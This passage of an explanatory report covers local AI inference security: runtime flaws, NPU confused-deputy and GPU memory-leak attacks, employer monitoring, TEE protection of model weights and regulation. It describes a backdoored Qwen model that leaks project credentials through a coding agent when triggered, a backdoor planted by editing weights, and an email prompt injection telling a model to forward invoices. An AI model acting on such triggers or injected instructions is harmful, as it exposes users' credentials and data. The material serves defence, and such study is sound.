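| Cyera's ten llama.cpp flaws | The same developers | Five still open on 1 June 2026, nearly 11 months after the first report | Apply the researchers' patches or avoid the affected features |
| Bleeding Llama | Ollama | Fairly quick, but the public warning came months later | Install version 0.17.1 or later |
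| First two Diffusers flaws | Hugging Face | 43 days | Install version 0.38.0 or later |
| Prompt injection in Apple's model | Apple | Fixed before RSAC published its findings | Install version 26.4 of iOS or macOS |
| Five malicious models | Hugging Face | About two days after publication | Delete the downloaded file and clean any infected computer |

The first row, from Willison's *GGML GGUF File Format Vulnerabilities*, shows that llama.cpp's developers can work quickly. The later delays may have been due more to disagreement over the reports than to the difficulty of the fixes.

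Users may not install a fix promptly if they don't know it affects security. Ollama fixed the Bleeding Llama flaw soon after Cyera reported it but didn't present the new version as a security update. @IT's *「CVE採番が数カ月放置された」Ollamaの脆弱性が危ない“3つの理由” 30万台に影響か* (2026) explains that the flaw then waited months for a CVE number, the public identifier that security scanners use to find vulnerable software, so a company could scan all its computers during that time and get no warning.

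Automatic updates would help, but the updater can also have flaws. The security firm Striga found two flaws in Ollama's Windows app that an attacker could combine to run code on the computer repeatedly. The Hacker News reports that both were still unpatched when Striga published them, more than 90 days after reporting them to the developers.

The newest version isn't always the safest. Llama.cpp's developers added the vulnerable unloading feature in December 2025, and the critical flaw from November 2026 affects only builds from b11450 onwards. An older copy would have avoided both but still had the older flaws. The project went through more than 3,200 new build numbers between June and November 2026. An app developer can't test and ship every build, so an app may contain a copy that is weeks or months old.

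Nobody knows how many local installations remain unpatched. Internet scans can count open servers, but not the runtimes on ordinary laptops or inside phone apps. These runtimes are harder to attack from outside, although a malicious model file can still reach them. A cloud service has no unpatched installations left once the provider has updated all its servers. Companies that run vLLM or SGLang themselves have to install the fixes on their own.

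Vendor-shipped models fall between these cases. Apple and Google can send a fix to hundreds of millions of devices, and many people will get it without doing anything. Hugging Face has less control over what it distributes. Users had downloaded the five malicious models 2,807 times before it removed them.

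## Can the NPU itself be used to break into a device?

On some devices, a malicious program can use the NPU to reach memory that the operating system would otherwise block. The attacker must already have a program on the device, so they can use the NPU to get further in but not to break in from the internet. Even a user who installs every fix for the runtime still depends on the chip and its driver, the software that passes work from apps to the chip. The broadest study mainly covered embedded and edge accelerators, the kind found in cameras and industrial equipment. For phones and laptops, most documented flaws are in drivers.

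### How an operating system keeps programs apart

All the programs on a phone share one main memory, but a game shouldn't be able to read a banking app's passwords. The operating system prevents this by giving each program its own virtual addresses. When a program reads from one, the memory management unit (MMU), a part of the CPU, looks it up in a page table and finds the physical address, the actual location in the memory chips.

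Each program has its own page table, which lists only the blocks of memory that the program may use. Two programs can therefore use the same virtual address and reach different data. If a program tries to use an address that isn't in its table, the MMU blocks the attempt. Only the kernel, the core of the operating system, may change the tables.

An NPU needs too much data for the CPU to pass along piece by piece, so it reads and writes main memory itself (direct memory access). These reads and writes don't go through the CPU's memory management unit (MMU), so without some other check the NPU could access the kernel's data or any app's.

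Many chips therefore have a second unit, an IOMMU (Arm calls its version an SMMU), between the NPU and main memory. It translates and checks addresses for devices much as the MMU does for programs, but it enforces only the limits set in the tables that the driver gives it.

### The NPU as a confused deputy

A confused deputy is a privileged component that acts for a less privileged caller without checking what the caller is allowed to do. A hotel porter with a master key would be a confused deputy if he fetched luggage from any room a guest asked him to.

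An accelerator can make the same mistake because its instructions consist largely of addresses. *WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) describes a simple matrix accelerator. The processor gives it the addresses of the inputs, the weights and the result, along with the matrix sizes, then sets a start bit. The accelerator runs whatever it has received. A wrong result address sends the output to the wrong place, and a wrong size makes the accelerator read or write past the end of the data.

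Danduri and Machiry (2026), in *Speed Kills*, present what they call the first in-depth study of confused-deputy attacks through AI accelerators. In slides with the same main title, Danduri explains the problem using an NPU from the chip maker NXP:

1. The driver gives the app access to a reserved region of memory, which the app, the kernel and the NPU share.
2. The driver adds the app's input and output buffers to the NPU's page tables.
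3. Software inside the app writes commands for the NPU into the reserved region, including the addresses of the buffers.
4. The driver submits the commands, and the NPU carries them out.

The NPU has only one set of page tables for all programs, and it has no record of which program sent which command. A malicious app can therefore put another program's address into the commands in the third step.

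The model in Danduri's example takes a picture of 224 by 224 pixels and writes 1,001 scores, one for each thing the picture might show. If an attacker changes the output address, the NPU writes the scores over some other data. If the attacker changes the input address, the NPU processes another program's memory as though it were the picture, and the attacker can study the result. (A command that simply copies data would be more useful to a thief than an image classifier.)

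An attacker could use a legitimate app with a small memory flaw, because Danduri's exploit needs to corrupt only four bytes of the app's memory.

Vendors chose this design for speed. Going through the kernel takes time, so they let apps communicate with the NPU as directly as possible and mapped whole regions of memory at once. Danduri warns that protecting the kernel's memory would not be enough, because programs could still interfere with one another.

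### Which devices did the researchers test?

Danduri and Machiry examined seven accelerators, from Google, Nvidia, Hailo, Texas Instruments, NXP, AWS (Amazon's cloud business) and Rockchip. Their tool, DeputyHunt, uses a language model to help extract the relevant details of each accelerator. *Speed Kills* reports that the attack is feasible on six of the seven, affecting more than 128 chip designs and over 100 million devices by the authors' count. The vendors acknowledged the work, and the flaw has the identifier CVE-2025-66425.

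The 100 million figure is an estimate of how many devices the flaw affects, not how many have been attacked. Owners of ordinary phones and laptops can learn very little from it, because the list of vendors doesn't include Apple, Qualcomm, Samsung, MediaTek, Intel or AMD, which make the NPUs in most of those devices. Google is on the list, but it makes accelerators for embedded boards as well as the chips in its Pixel phones, so its inclusion doesn't by itself mean that Pixels are vulnerable.

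Some press coverage makes the problem sound more widespread. *AI chips inside everyday devices emerge as new cyber risk*, in The New Indian Express, begins with a warning about chips in smartphones. It attributes the study to researchers at New York University and the University of California, Santa Barbara, and also describes a flaw that the security company Kaspersky found in Qualcomm's phone chips. That flaw is in the BootROM, the code that starts the chip, and has nothing to do with running AI models. A reader could easily combine the two findings and conclude that most phones have a vulnerable NPU, which neither finding shows.

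The phone and laptop makers' NPUs may have the same weakness, since their designers also want speed. Its severity would depend on whether the drivers keep separate tables for each app and check the addresses in the app's commands.

### Driver flaws in phones and laptops

An NPU driver has to accept complicated requests from ordinary apps, and much of it typically runs with the kernel's privileges. A mistake in the driver can therefore help an attacker even if the NPU's own memory protection works well.

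Security researchers have been studying these drivers for several years. The Black Hat conference talk *Attacking NPUs of Multiple Platforms* (2023) covered the NPU in Samsung's Exynos phone chips. *(Mis)adventures with Copilot+* (2025), also from Black Hat, examined the Windows drivers for Copilot+ PCs and presented a bug involving two NPU vendors.

Vulners, a vulnerability database, describes two other flaws, both in Samsung's chips (*CVE-2025-54331* and *PT-2025-45021*). INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes another in Intel's Windows driver (*CVE-2025-20622*, 2025). Intel announced fixes for its NPU drivers in November 2025 (Intel, 2025), February 2026 (Intel, 2026) and May 2026 (Intel's May 2026 advisory).

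| Component | Flaw | Possible effect | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPU of Samsung's Exynos 1380 | Uses a memory address without checking it | Disruption, but no theft or alteration of data | Low impact |
| NPU of Samsung's Exynos chips | Reads past the end of a buffer | Typically a crash or a leak of nearby data | Not given |
| Intel's Windows NPU driver before version 32.0.100.4023 | Leaves sensitive data in place before reuse | Another program could read the data | Low |
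| Intel's NPU drivers, November 2025 | Several | Denial of service, exposure of information | Medium |
| Intel's NPU drivers and firmware, February and May 2026 | Several | Higher privileges, denial of service | Medium |

The flaws that can give a program higher privileges matter most. In the attack on Android apps that use llama.cpp, described in the previous section, the attacker could run code, but Android confined it to one app. A flaw in a driver that the app can reach might let the code escape that confinement.

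These notices describe what an attacker could do with a flaw, but not whether anyone has done it. The number of published flaws is a poor guide to which NPU is safest, because it depends partly on how hard people have looked for them and how much the manufacturer discloses.

### Chatbot answers left in GPU memory

A program can also steal data that another program has left behind in an accelerator. The best-known case is *LeftoverLocals*, a flaw in GPUs, not NPUs, that Trail of Bits published in January 2024. It matters here because most downloaded models run on GPUs and because NPUs have a similar kind of memory.

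A GPU has a small, fast "local memory" that holds the numbers it is working on. On the affected GPUs, nothing cleared this memory between programs. An attacker could read the leftover contents with a GPU program of fewer than ten lines, which needed no special privileges on most systems. The security company Trail of Bits demonstrated an attack on llama.cpp running a 7-billion-weight model on an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT desktop card.

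The attacker first has to identify the model. The card leaks about 5.5 megabytes for each of the model's 33 layers, or roughly 181 megabytes in total. Around 80 megabytes of that is weights, which is enough to recognise a public model. The attacker can then download the full model.

The attacker next looks for the last layer of the model, which multiplies a table of weights W by a short list of numbers h:

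scores for the next token = W × h.

The table is far too large to steal from local memory, but the attacker already has it from the download. The list h is only about 4 kilobytes, so the attacker can steal all of it, do the multiplication and work out each token of the victim's answer. The recovered text had some missing, repeated or wrong words but was easy to follow.

Trail of Bits made this demonstration easier by replacing llama.cpp's routine for the last step with a more conventional one that kept all of h in local memory. An attack on the unmodified program would require more complicated mathematics.

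The team tested 11 devices from seven GPU makers and found the leak on hardware from Apple, Qualcomm and AMD. Google confirmed that some GPUs from Imagination, another designer of phone graphics, were also affected. Nvidia and Arm said theirs were not. At the time of publication, the fixes were incomplete:

- Apple had fixed its A17 and M3 chips, but a MacBook Air with an M2 still leaked when the team retested it on 10 January 2024.
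- Qualcomm had new firmware for some devices.
- AMD was still investigating.
- Imagination had released a fix to its customers in December 2023.

NPUs also have fast working memory that several programs may use in turn. *SESAME* (2020), which describes a more secure design for AI accelerators, explains how an attacker could wait for a victim's job to finish, then start a computation without loading any data, so that the accelerator computes on whatever data the victim left in that memory. The Intel driver flaw that INCIBE describes is a similar mistake in real NPU software, but its low severity rating suggests that an attacker would gain much less from it than from LeftoverLocals.

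*SESAME* also shows that the layers of VGG16, an image model, use different amounts of memory bandwidth. So even if the memory is cleared, a program that can read the chip's bandwidth counters might work out which kind of model another program is running, without seeing any of its data.

### Timing Intel's power-saving

*GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) describes a leak in Intel's Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), a matrix unit inside the cores of Xeon server processors, so this isn't an NPU flaw either, and it doesn't affect ordinary laptops.

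AMX saves power by shutting down in stages when idle. If the unit has to wake up first, a single instruction can take up to 20,000 clock cycles longer (about 7 microseconds at 3 GHz). An attacker with a program on the same core can time one AMX instruction. If it finishes quickly, another program has used the unit recently.

By timing AMX, the attacker can guess whether a model saw a particular example in training. Some models skip their later layers when they are already confident of an answer, and models tend to be more confident about examples from their training. If the timing shows that the model stopped early, it is more likely to have seen the example before. With a language-type model, the guess was right 81% of the time. The attack caught 78% of the training examples and wrongly flagged 16% of the others, so if only one in 100 of the attacker's candidates came from the training data,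 about 95% of the positive results would be wrong.

The researchers also used AMX to make Spectre, a known attack, work over a noisy network. The attack can read a victim's memory, but at 0.067 bits per second it would take about half an hour to read a 128-bit encryption key, even without errors.

First author Joshua Kalyanapu, quoted by the lead researchers' university, calls this the first vulnerability that allows a successful attack on AI privacy through hardware (NC State, 2025). That is true only under a narrow definition of privacy. Kalyanapu distinguishes stealing stored data from inferring things that aren't stored, such as whether a document was in the training set. LeftoverLocals had already exposed people's chatbot answers through hardware, which most users would consider a privacy problem.

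In June 2024 Lenovo released a firmware update for the most serious variants. The researchers' preferred general fix is to power AMX off whenever the processor switches programs, so that its state reveals nothing about the previous program. In their tests, this raised power consumption by 2 to 12%, depending on how often the processor switched.

Kalyanapu and colleagues argue that other accelerators with similar power-saving features, including NPUs, could leak in the same way, but they tested only AMX. Energy measurements by Cai and colleagues showed that phone NPUs do go to sleep when idle, which makes this plausible.

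If an attacker learned about a model's training data, someone using a downloaded public model would lose little, but a company that had trained the model on its own customer records could lose much more. The timing could also reveal which experts a mixture-of-experts model used, which depends partly on the prompt. Kalyanapu and colleagues identified the expert correctly every time in one test, but knowing the expert reveals far less than reading the prompt would.

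### What the defences cost

The IOMMU can stop a confused-deputy attack if the driver gives each app its own tables and switches tables whenever the NPU starts another app's job. An app could still put a false address into its commands, but the IOMMU would block it. El-Hadedy points out that this fails if the attacker controls the operating system, which sets up the IOMMU.

A memory firewall can also protect data inside the NPU from other parts of the chip. In *Tessera* (2026), a design for edge accelerators, only the NPU's own memory-access unit can use a protected part of the NPU's working memory. The hardware cancels requests from any other device. TrustZone, an isolated part of Arm processors, sets the rules, so a compromised operating system can't change them.

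Another approach is to check each job before it runs. Danduri proposes that the driver inspect every address in the commands, or that the NPU confirm each memory region with the main processor before using it. The first option may require vendors to open the closed-source code that builds the commands, because the driver has to know where the addresses are in them.

Danduri and Machiry's version, which checks memory regions on demand, made programs about 15% slower in a simulator. An automatically compiled list of their results gives slowdowns from 0.56% for a matrix multiplication to 47.46% for MobileNetV2, an image model designed for phones. If that list is accurate, the 15% figure could be too low for the kind of work that an NPU usually does.

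El-Hadedy's WADJET moves the check into separate hardware. A trusted circuit board approves each job, encrypts it and gives it a number. A gate in front of the accelerator decrypts the whole job and checks that nobody has altered or repeated it before letting it run. Checking each instruction separately would be weaker, since in a software model this accepted jobs that mixed instructions from two approved jobs.

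On a prototype running a small language model, the gate let through all 21,000 approved jobs and blocked all 14,700 that El-Hadedy had altered or resent. It added about ten microseconds per job, or about 2 milliseconds for each pass of the model, which needed 210 jobs. On the phones that Cai and colleagues tested, handing a single operation to the NPU took 20 to 30 microseconds, so a similar check on every operation would lengthen each handover by a third to a half.

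WADJET probably suits a factory camera better than a phone. The camera can run the same approved model for years, while a phone's apps keep loading new models and moving their data around in memory. The gate also controls only which jobs run, so it doesn't protect the data at the addresses those jobs use.

Clearing memory between programs is simpler. Tessera does this in hardware, by filling the NPU's working memory with zeros before another task can start. Writing 5 MB of zeros at 50 GB/s takes 0.1 milliseconds, so the delay should be small, though it would add up if the NPU switched tasks thousands of times a second.

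Clearing local memory in software is less reliable. Trail of Bits suggested that each GPU program erase its local memory before ending, but every developer would have to remember to do so. The compiler, which translates the program for the chip, may also remove the erasing step because nothing in the program uses the memory afterwards.

A smaller driver gives an attacker fewer functions to exploit. The manufacturer can remove requests that apps don't need, or let only one system service use the driver and have apps send their requests through it. The extra step takes time, and vendors had let apps communicate with the NPU directly to avoid that delay. Address checks also make the driver larger, and the new code may have flaws.

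## What can employers and device makers still control?

An employer can decide which programs run on the laptops it owns, and a device maker can decide which apps use the model it ships. Both can also check that a model file is the one its publisher released. But an employer has little control over a worker's own computer, and a device maker that protects its own model doesn't prevent the owner from running a different one.

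### One company laptop

Suppose an accountant wants help with a confidential spreadsheet, but her company has blocked chatbot websites. She installs Ollama on her company laptop and downloads gpt-oss-20b, a file of about 14 gigabytes.

The company's network monitoring may detect the download. Encryption hides the contents, but monitoring can usually identify which site sent the data and how much it sent. If she downloads the model at home or copies it from a USB stick, the office network may have no record of it. Her chats with the model don't cross the network either, because the chat window sends each prompt to Ollama over the loopback address, an internal route that never leaves the laptop. Someone reading a report on visits to AI websites would therefore get the false impression that she had stopped using AI.

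The laptop itself shows much more. Many companies install endpoint security software, which reports a computer's files, programs and connections to the employer.

| Sign on the laptop | What it can show | Innocent causes | How it can be missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model file | Which model she has, if its checksum matches a known one | A model that came with an approved app | The file is on an external drive or in an encrypted archive |
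| Runtime | That software for running models is installed, and when it runs | An approved app that includes llama.cpp | The runtime is part of another program |
| Listening port | That a model server is running, and whether other machines can reach it | Another program that uses the same port | The chat app runs the model without a server |
| Processor and memory load | That something demanding is running | Video editing, games, large calculations | The model is small or the prompts are short |

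The model file is the best evidence that a worker has a local model. GGUF files begin with the letters "GGUF", so a scanner can recognise them even if the worker has renamed them. An open Ollama port is the most urgent finding if other machines can reach it, because Ollama doesn't require a password.

NPU load is a poor sign that someone is running a downloaded model. These models mostly run on the CPU or GPU, so an employer that monitored only the NPU would mostly detect video-call effects, such as background blur, and the vendor's own features.

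Processor load alone would also cause many false alarms. Suppose 100 of a company's 5,000 laptops have a downloaded model, and a rule based on load catches 80 of them but also flags 4% of the others. That makes 196 false alarms, so about 71% of the alerts would be wrong. Requiring a model file as well would remove most of these but miss anyone who keeps the file on an external drive. (The rates are invented.)

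The company cannot tell from these signs what the accountant asked. To find out, it would have to read her saved chats or record her screen, and it might collect medical questions and private messages along with the spreadsheet. The company would also be creating a central store of sensitive text, which local inference otherwise avoids. Recording which models and runtimes are installed is much less intrusive, and gives the company enough information to raise the matter with her.

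### Allow-lists and built-in models

An allow-list stops unapproved programs from running, so the employer doesn't have to look for signs of them afterwards. Windows' App Control for Business, for example, can limit a laptop to programs that the company has approved, so Ollama won't start unless it's on the list.

An allow-list covers programs, but a model is a data file. A developer whose laptop allows the Python programming language can load a model with a few lines of code, and an approved browser can run a small model inside a web page. The company could block these routes too, but developers need Python and nearly everyone needs a browser. Allow-lists therefore work better on an accountant's laptop than on a programmer's, though the programmer is probably more likely to want a local model.

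Employers can also turn off models that come with software. Chrome has a policy for its built-in model, and Windows has policies for features such as Recall. Turning a feature off makes sense where it keeps sensitive records or lets any website use the model. But if a company disables every built-in model and blocks every chatbot, some workers may download a model that has no vendor filter or automatic updates. Offering an approved local model, with a simple way to request others, might make this less likely.

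### Signed files and a list of models

A company that approves a model needs to know that it has the right file. The publisher can calculate a checksum, a short number that depends on every part of the file, and sign it with a private key. The company then verifies the signature with the publisher's public key. If anyone has altered the file, the check fails.

Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to establish a model's origin before testing its behaviour, and to record its integrity as an open risk if it has no signature (Help Net Security, *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, 2026). Their advice appears in a joint paper that Scovetta announced in October in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (2026).

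The order matters because tests can miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model receives a particular trigger. The security company ProjectDiscovery put one into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using a public dataset and a rented GPU. When the researchers ran the model through Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, the trigger caused the model to leak a project's credentials. Help Net Security reports that, in another experiment, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's weights. A tester who doesn't know the trigger could ask thousands of questions without finding either backdoor.

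Checking a signature would expose an altered copy passed off as Alibaba's original. It wouldn't help if the company trusted the attacker as a publisher, or if the original developer had added the backdoor.

Quantisation also changes the file's contents, so the original signature no longer matches. A volunteer can sign the new file, but that only shows which volunteer made it. The company could download the signed original, quantise it and sign the result itself. It would still have to test the quantised version, because the attack by Egashira and colleagues works even when an innocent person quantises the model.

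An inventory makes these checks useful later. For each approved model, the company can record the publisher, checksum, quantisation format, test results and the machines that have a copy. When Hugging Face removed the five malicious models described earlier, the downloaded copies remained on people's computers. A company with an inventory of checksums could have found its copies within hours instead of having to search every disk.

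Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026) extends provenance (evidence of where something came from and how it was made) beyond a model's weights. Tool descriptions, agent instructions and the indexes a model searches also affect its behaviour, so an attacker can tamper with those instead. Provenance doesn't prevent every attack, because a genuine document from a known supplier can still contain a prompt injection.

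The advice is for AI systems that an organisation deploys deliberately. It helps with the model on the accountant's laptop only after the company knows about the model and has decided whether to approve it.

### When the worker owns the device

Most of these controls fail if the accountant uses her own laptop. The company can't normally scan the laptop's files, and she may reasonably refuse to install software that would allow this. On a phone, an employer can manage a separate work area without seeing the personal apps, but a local model would usually be one of those personal apps.

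The employer can still control its own data. It can allow sensitive files to be opened only on managed devices, or let people view them in a browser without downloading them. It can also block people from copying text from work apps into personal ones. These measures apply equally to a local model, a cloud chatbot and a personal email account, so the employer doesn't have to detect the model.

An employer's controls aren't complete. An accountant could photograph a spreadsheet or retype the important numbers. If she gives the data to a cloud chatbot, the provider may have a log that helps an investigation. If she gives it to a local model, the only evidence may be on a laptop that the company has no right to examine.

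### The device maker's own model

A device maker has more control over its own model because apps usually reach it through a system service instead of loading the weights. An app sends text to the service, which runs the model and returns the answer. The maker can decide which apps may use the service, limit how often they call it and filter what goes in and out. For example, it can require an app to be open on the screen so that a hidden program can't use the model.

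The service can also limit the damage from a hijacked model. Microsoft recommends a "deterministic mediator", ordinary software outside the model that decides whether to carry out each action the model suggests. Suppose an email contains an instruction to forward every invoice to a stranger. The model may follow that instruction, but the mediator could let it only draft messages and require the user to send them. The mediator could also restrict the recipients or the number of messages per hour. It holds the password for the email account, so the model can't bypass it by contacting the server directly.

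This is more dependable than having a second model judge whether an action looks safe, because the same hidden text might fool both. But permitted actions can still cause harm, such as writing a misleading draft that a busy user might send. Microsoft recommends separate approval or a fail-safe for anything irreversible.

The maker can use an update to change the filters, replace the model or withdraw it, but not on a device that stays offline. The maker could instead grant permission to use the model as a lease, which expires unless the device renews it with fresh evidence that its software is in an approved state. The model would then stop working even on a device that never reconnects, provided that the owner can't extend the lease by changing the clock. But the user would need the maker's continuing permission to run the model.

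### How people steal weights from devices

All these controls work only if users run the model through the maker's software. Anyone who copies the weights can run them in another runtime without the filters. They could also sell the model or use it to develop prompt injections that work on other people's devices.

Stealing an unprotected model can be as simple as opening the app's installation package and copying a file. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study which found that most mobile apps left their models unprotected. The others encrypted the model file, but the app had to decrypt the weights before using them, and an attacker could then copy them from memory. The study is evidence that models are easy to steal, but it doesn't show that theft is common.

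An attacker who controls the operating system can read any app's memory, and there are many possible ways to attack a phone's operating system. According to *FlexServe* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the Linux kernel, on which Android is based, has 40 million lines of code and 9,756 reported vulnerabilities. That total explains why both research teams assume that an attacker may take over the operating system, though it doesn't mean that a current phone has thousands of unfixed flaws.

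### A model inside TrustZone

TrustZone, an isolated part of Arm processors, is the usual basis for a TEE on a phone. Device makers mostly use it for small jobs such as protecting keys. By contrast, an 8-billion-weight model at 8 bits per weight needs about 8 gigabytes of memory. Makers also normally leave the NPU under the ordinary operating system's control.

Permanently reserving 8 gigabytes of memory for a model would leave too little for everything else. Wu and colleagues found that a OnePlus 12 phone with 16 gigabytes was using 8.83 gigabytes just after it started. On their test board, a database ran 43% slower when the trusted execution environment (TEE) reserved 8 gigabytes for a model.

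Loading the model only when someone needs it is slow. Wang and colleagues, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, measured a simple version of this approach with Llama 3 8B and a 512-token prompt. Preparing the model took 11.6 seconds: 4.2 to find memory for the weights, 4.1 to load them, 0.9 to decrypt them and the rest mainly to start the software. The CPU then took 164.6 seconds to process the prompt, so the user would have waited almost three minutes for the first word.

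Their system, TZ-LLM, reduces the wait by doing several of these jobs at once:

1. The device stores the weights in encrypted form. It also encrypts the model's key, and only the TEE's own small operating system can decrypt that key.
2. When an app sends a prompt, a modified llama.cpp starts inside the TEE from a saved state, which avoids most of the start-up time.
3. The TEE asks the ordinary operating system for memory. TrustZone can protect only eight regions, each in one unbroken block, so the operating system first has to move other apps' data out of the way.
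4. The ordinary system loads encrypted weights into the new memory. TrustZone then blocks outside access to it, and the TEE decrypts the weights.
5. The model starts on its first layer while the next layers are still loading. It uses the layers in a fixed order, so the system knows which weights to fetch next.
6. After the answer, the TEE erases the weights and returns the memory, starting with the last layers. If there is room, it keeps the first layers so that the next prompt can start sooner.

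A mixture-of-experts model suits this method less well, because TZ-LLM has to load every expert, including some that it may not use.

### Sharing the NPU with ordinary apps

The TEE also needs the NPU, which ran prefill 12.5 times as fast as the CPU did in the team's tests. But a camera app may need the NPU at the same time. Moving the whole NPU driver into the TEE would add more than 60,000 lines of code to the part of the system that must be trustworthy, and restarting the driver each time the NPU switched between the TEE and other apps would take 32 milliseconds.

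TZ-LLM splits the driver instead. The ordinary driver still manages the queue and the power supply, and a driver of about 1,000 lines in the TEE runs only the protected jobs. When the model needs the NPU, the TEE puts an empty placeholder in the ordinary queue. Once the placeholder's turn comes, the TEE driver does the following:

1. It blocks the ordinary operating system from the NPU's controls.
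2. It waits for any job that is already running to finish.
3. It gives the NPU access to the protected memory and starts the model's job.
4. When the job is done, it removes that access and returns the NPU to the ordinary driver.

The driver must wait for the earlier job to finish before opening the protected memory. Otherwise, a malicious app could use that job to copy the weights, as in the confused-deputy attacks described earlier. The TEE driver also checks that each protected job is one it prepared, hasn't already run and is next in line, in case a compromised operating system repeats or reorders the jobs.

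### What the protection costs

Wang and colleagues found that TZ-LLM cut the time to the first token by 76 to 91% compared with the simple version. Compared with an unprotected system that loads the weights from storage for every prompt, TZ-LLM on average took 5 to 28% longer to produce the first token, depending on the model and type of task, and generated the remaining tokens 1 to 5% more slowly.

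The delay was worst with medium-length prompts. The first token took 22 to 55% longer with a 128-token prompt, compared with 10 to 15% longer at 512 tokens. The NPU takes long enough to process a long prompt that much of the loading and decryption can happen at the same time. With a very short prompt, both systems spend most of their time waiting for storage.

These figures make the design look a little better than it is, because a phone that uses its model often might keep the weights in memory. Compared with an unprotected system that kept them there, TZ-LLM's overhead reached 8.5 times in the worst case, but was only 13 to 19% with 512-token prompts. Keeping more layers in protected memory would shorten the delay but leave less memory for other apps.

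The effect on other software was modest. Sharing the NPU with the TEE slowed two image-recognition programs by up to 3.8% more than ordinary sharing did. Scores on Geekbench, a set of common computing tasks, fell by up to 6.7% while the model was loading.

The researchers ran all these tests on a development board with a 6-TOPS NPU. A flagship phone would process the prompt faster, which would leave less time to hide the loading. The researchers inspected Qualcomm's open-source NPU driver and expect they could split it the same way, but they haven't built that version.

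### FlexServe's alternative

FlexServe, from the same university institute, can protect pieces of memory wherever they are, so it doesn't have to search for one unbroken block. A small trusted program manages a second set of page tables beneath the operating system's own. To protect a piece of memory, the program removes it from those tables, which stops the operating system from reading it. The operating system can still request the memory back when other apps need room.

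| | TZ-LLM | FlexServe |
|---|---|---|
| Protected memory | Unbroken blocks | Separate pieces anywhere in memory |
| Time to obtain about 8 GB | Up to 4.2 seconds, partly hidden behind other work | 0.57 seconds |
| NPU driver for protected jobs | About 1,000 lines inside the TEE | The ordinary driver, isolated while the model uses it |
| Loss of decode speed compared with an unprotected system | 1.3 to 4.9% | 0.6 to 6.3% |
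| Effect on other programs | Up to 6.7% while loading | 2.5% on average while protection is on |

Wu and colleagues report that FlexServe produced the first token 10 times as fast as a simple TrustZone design and 2.44 times as fast as an improved one. The improved design resembles TZ-LLM, since it overlaps the same jobs and uses the NPU, but it isn't the same system, so the 2.44 figure doesn't directly compare FlexServe with TZ-LLM.

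Wang and colleagues considered a second set of page tables but rejected it, partly because it slows other programs while protection is on. FlexServe turns protection off when nobody has used the model for a while. But Wang and colleagues point out that the system must clear the protected memory before it does this, so the next user has to wait for the weights to load again. FlexServe is probably better for a phone whose memory is nearly full, and TZ-LLM's simpler hardware boundary may be easier to trust.

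Neither design defends against physical attacks, such as reading the memory chips directly. Many security papers leave these attacks out, but that matters more here because the person trying to steal the weights may own the phone. Extracting data from the chips takes skill and equipment, so the TEE would still stop most owners. A well-funded competitor might have both, and would need only one successful extraction to get the weights.

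FlexServe protects the user's conversation less than the model's weights. If the prompt comes from an ordinary app, an attacker who controls the operating system can read the prompt and answer in that app, even though the model stays protected. FlexServe can protect both the conversation and the model only if the app also runs inside the TEE.

### Releasing the key only to approved software

A model provider may want proof that a device will protect the weights before sending it the key to decrypt them. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes a way to do this for servers. The provider distributes encrypted files and sets a policy for which machines may have the key. A separate key service checks each machine's attestation and releases the key only if the attestation matches the policy.

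A phone maker could do the same for a vendor-shipped model. The policy might require a particular version of the runtime, the approved filters and a TEE without known flaws. If the owner replaced the runtime with one that had no filters, the attestation would change and the phone wouldn't get the key. This ties the model to approved software, which file encryption alone can't do.

Microsoft recommends requiring both attestation, which checks the device and its runtime, and signatures, which check that the model is genuine. An approved runtime can still load a poisoned model, and a valid signature doesn't show that the device running the model is uncompromised. The attestation evidence also has to cover the NPU's driver and the NPU's direct access to memory, or a privileged program may be able to read the weights while the NPU is using them.

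FlexServe can also sign each answer, together with a checksum of the prompt, so that a remote computer can verify which software produced it. An employer could then accept document summaries only from an approved model. The signature covers only that answer, so the employer can't tell whether the worker asked another model the same question first.

### The other model on the same machine

TZ-LLM and FlexServe protect a vendor's model from the user, but they don't stop the user from installing llama.cpp in the ordinary part of the same phone and loading a different model. Their tests used open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families, which anyone can download without breaking into a TEE.

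To prevent people from running unapproved models, a device maker would have to approve every program, limit what code those programs can download and stop browsers from running models inside web pages. The operating system can't easily recognise a model by its calculations, because games and photo editors also multiply large tables of numbers. Blocking known model files would work only until someone changed the format.

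Phones are closer than PCs to letting the maker decide which models can run. A maker that controls the main app store could refuse apps that load models chosen by the user, or require those apps to include a filter. That would probably reduce casual misuse, such as making fake nudes with an app, and make it harder for malware to bring its own model. It would do little to stop people who already make abuse images on PCs, because they could keep using their old computers and files.

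Restricting devices to models the maker has approved would also burden ordinary users. They would have to accept the maker's choice of model, including its filters and updates, or send their prompts to a cloud service. Someone who relies on a particular medical or minority-language model could lose it because the maker didn't think it worth approving. Small developers would need permission from a company that may sell a competing model.

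Researchers would lose even more, because an approved runtime probably wouldn't let them retrain a model, remove its refusals or inspect its weights. The maker could give selected researchers special devices, but it would then decide who may look for faults in its own product.

Locking makes more sense on a laptop that a company owns. The accountant's employer can give a programmer different permissions, and she can still use her own computer at home. A maker that locked every device it sold would leave its customers no such choice, unless it let owners unlock them, as some phone makers already do for people who want to install another operating system. People determined to misuse a model would unlock theirs too. (The next section considers whether governments could require restrictions in the chips themselves.)

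## What can governments still reach?

Governments have the most leverage over a model just before its release, when one identifiable company holds the weights. They have less leverage over the websites and app stores that distribute copies, and very little over a chip that someone already owns. Once a model runs on a private device, the main tool left is criminal law, which works only if the police find out what the person did.

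### Duties on the developer

AI laws mostly choose which models to regulate by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk", one that could affect the whole EU market, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. A lower threshold of 10^23 operations, about what it takes to train a model with one billion weights, helps to decide whether a model counts as general-purpose.

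A common rule of thumb shows which local models reach the higher mark:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens.

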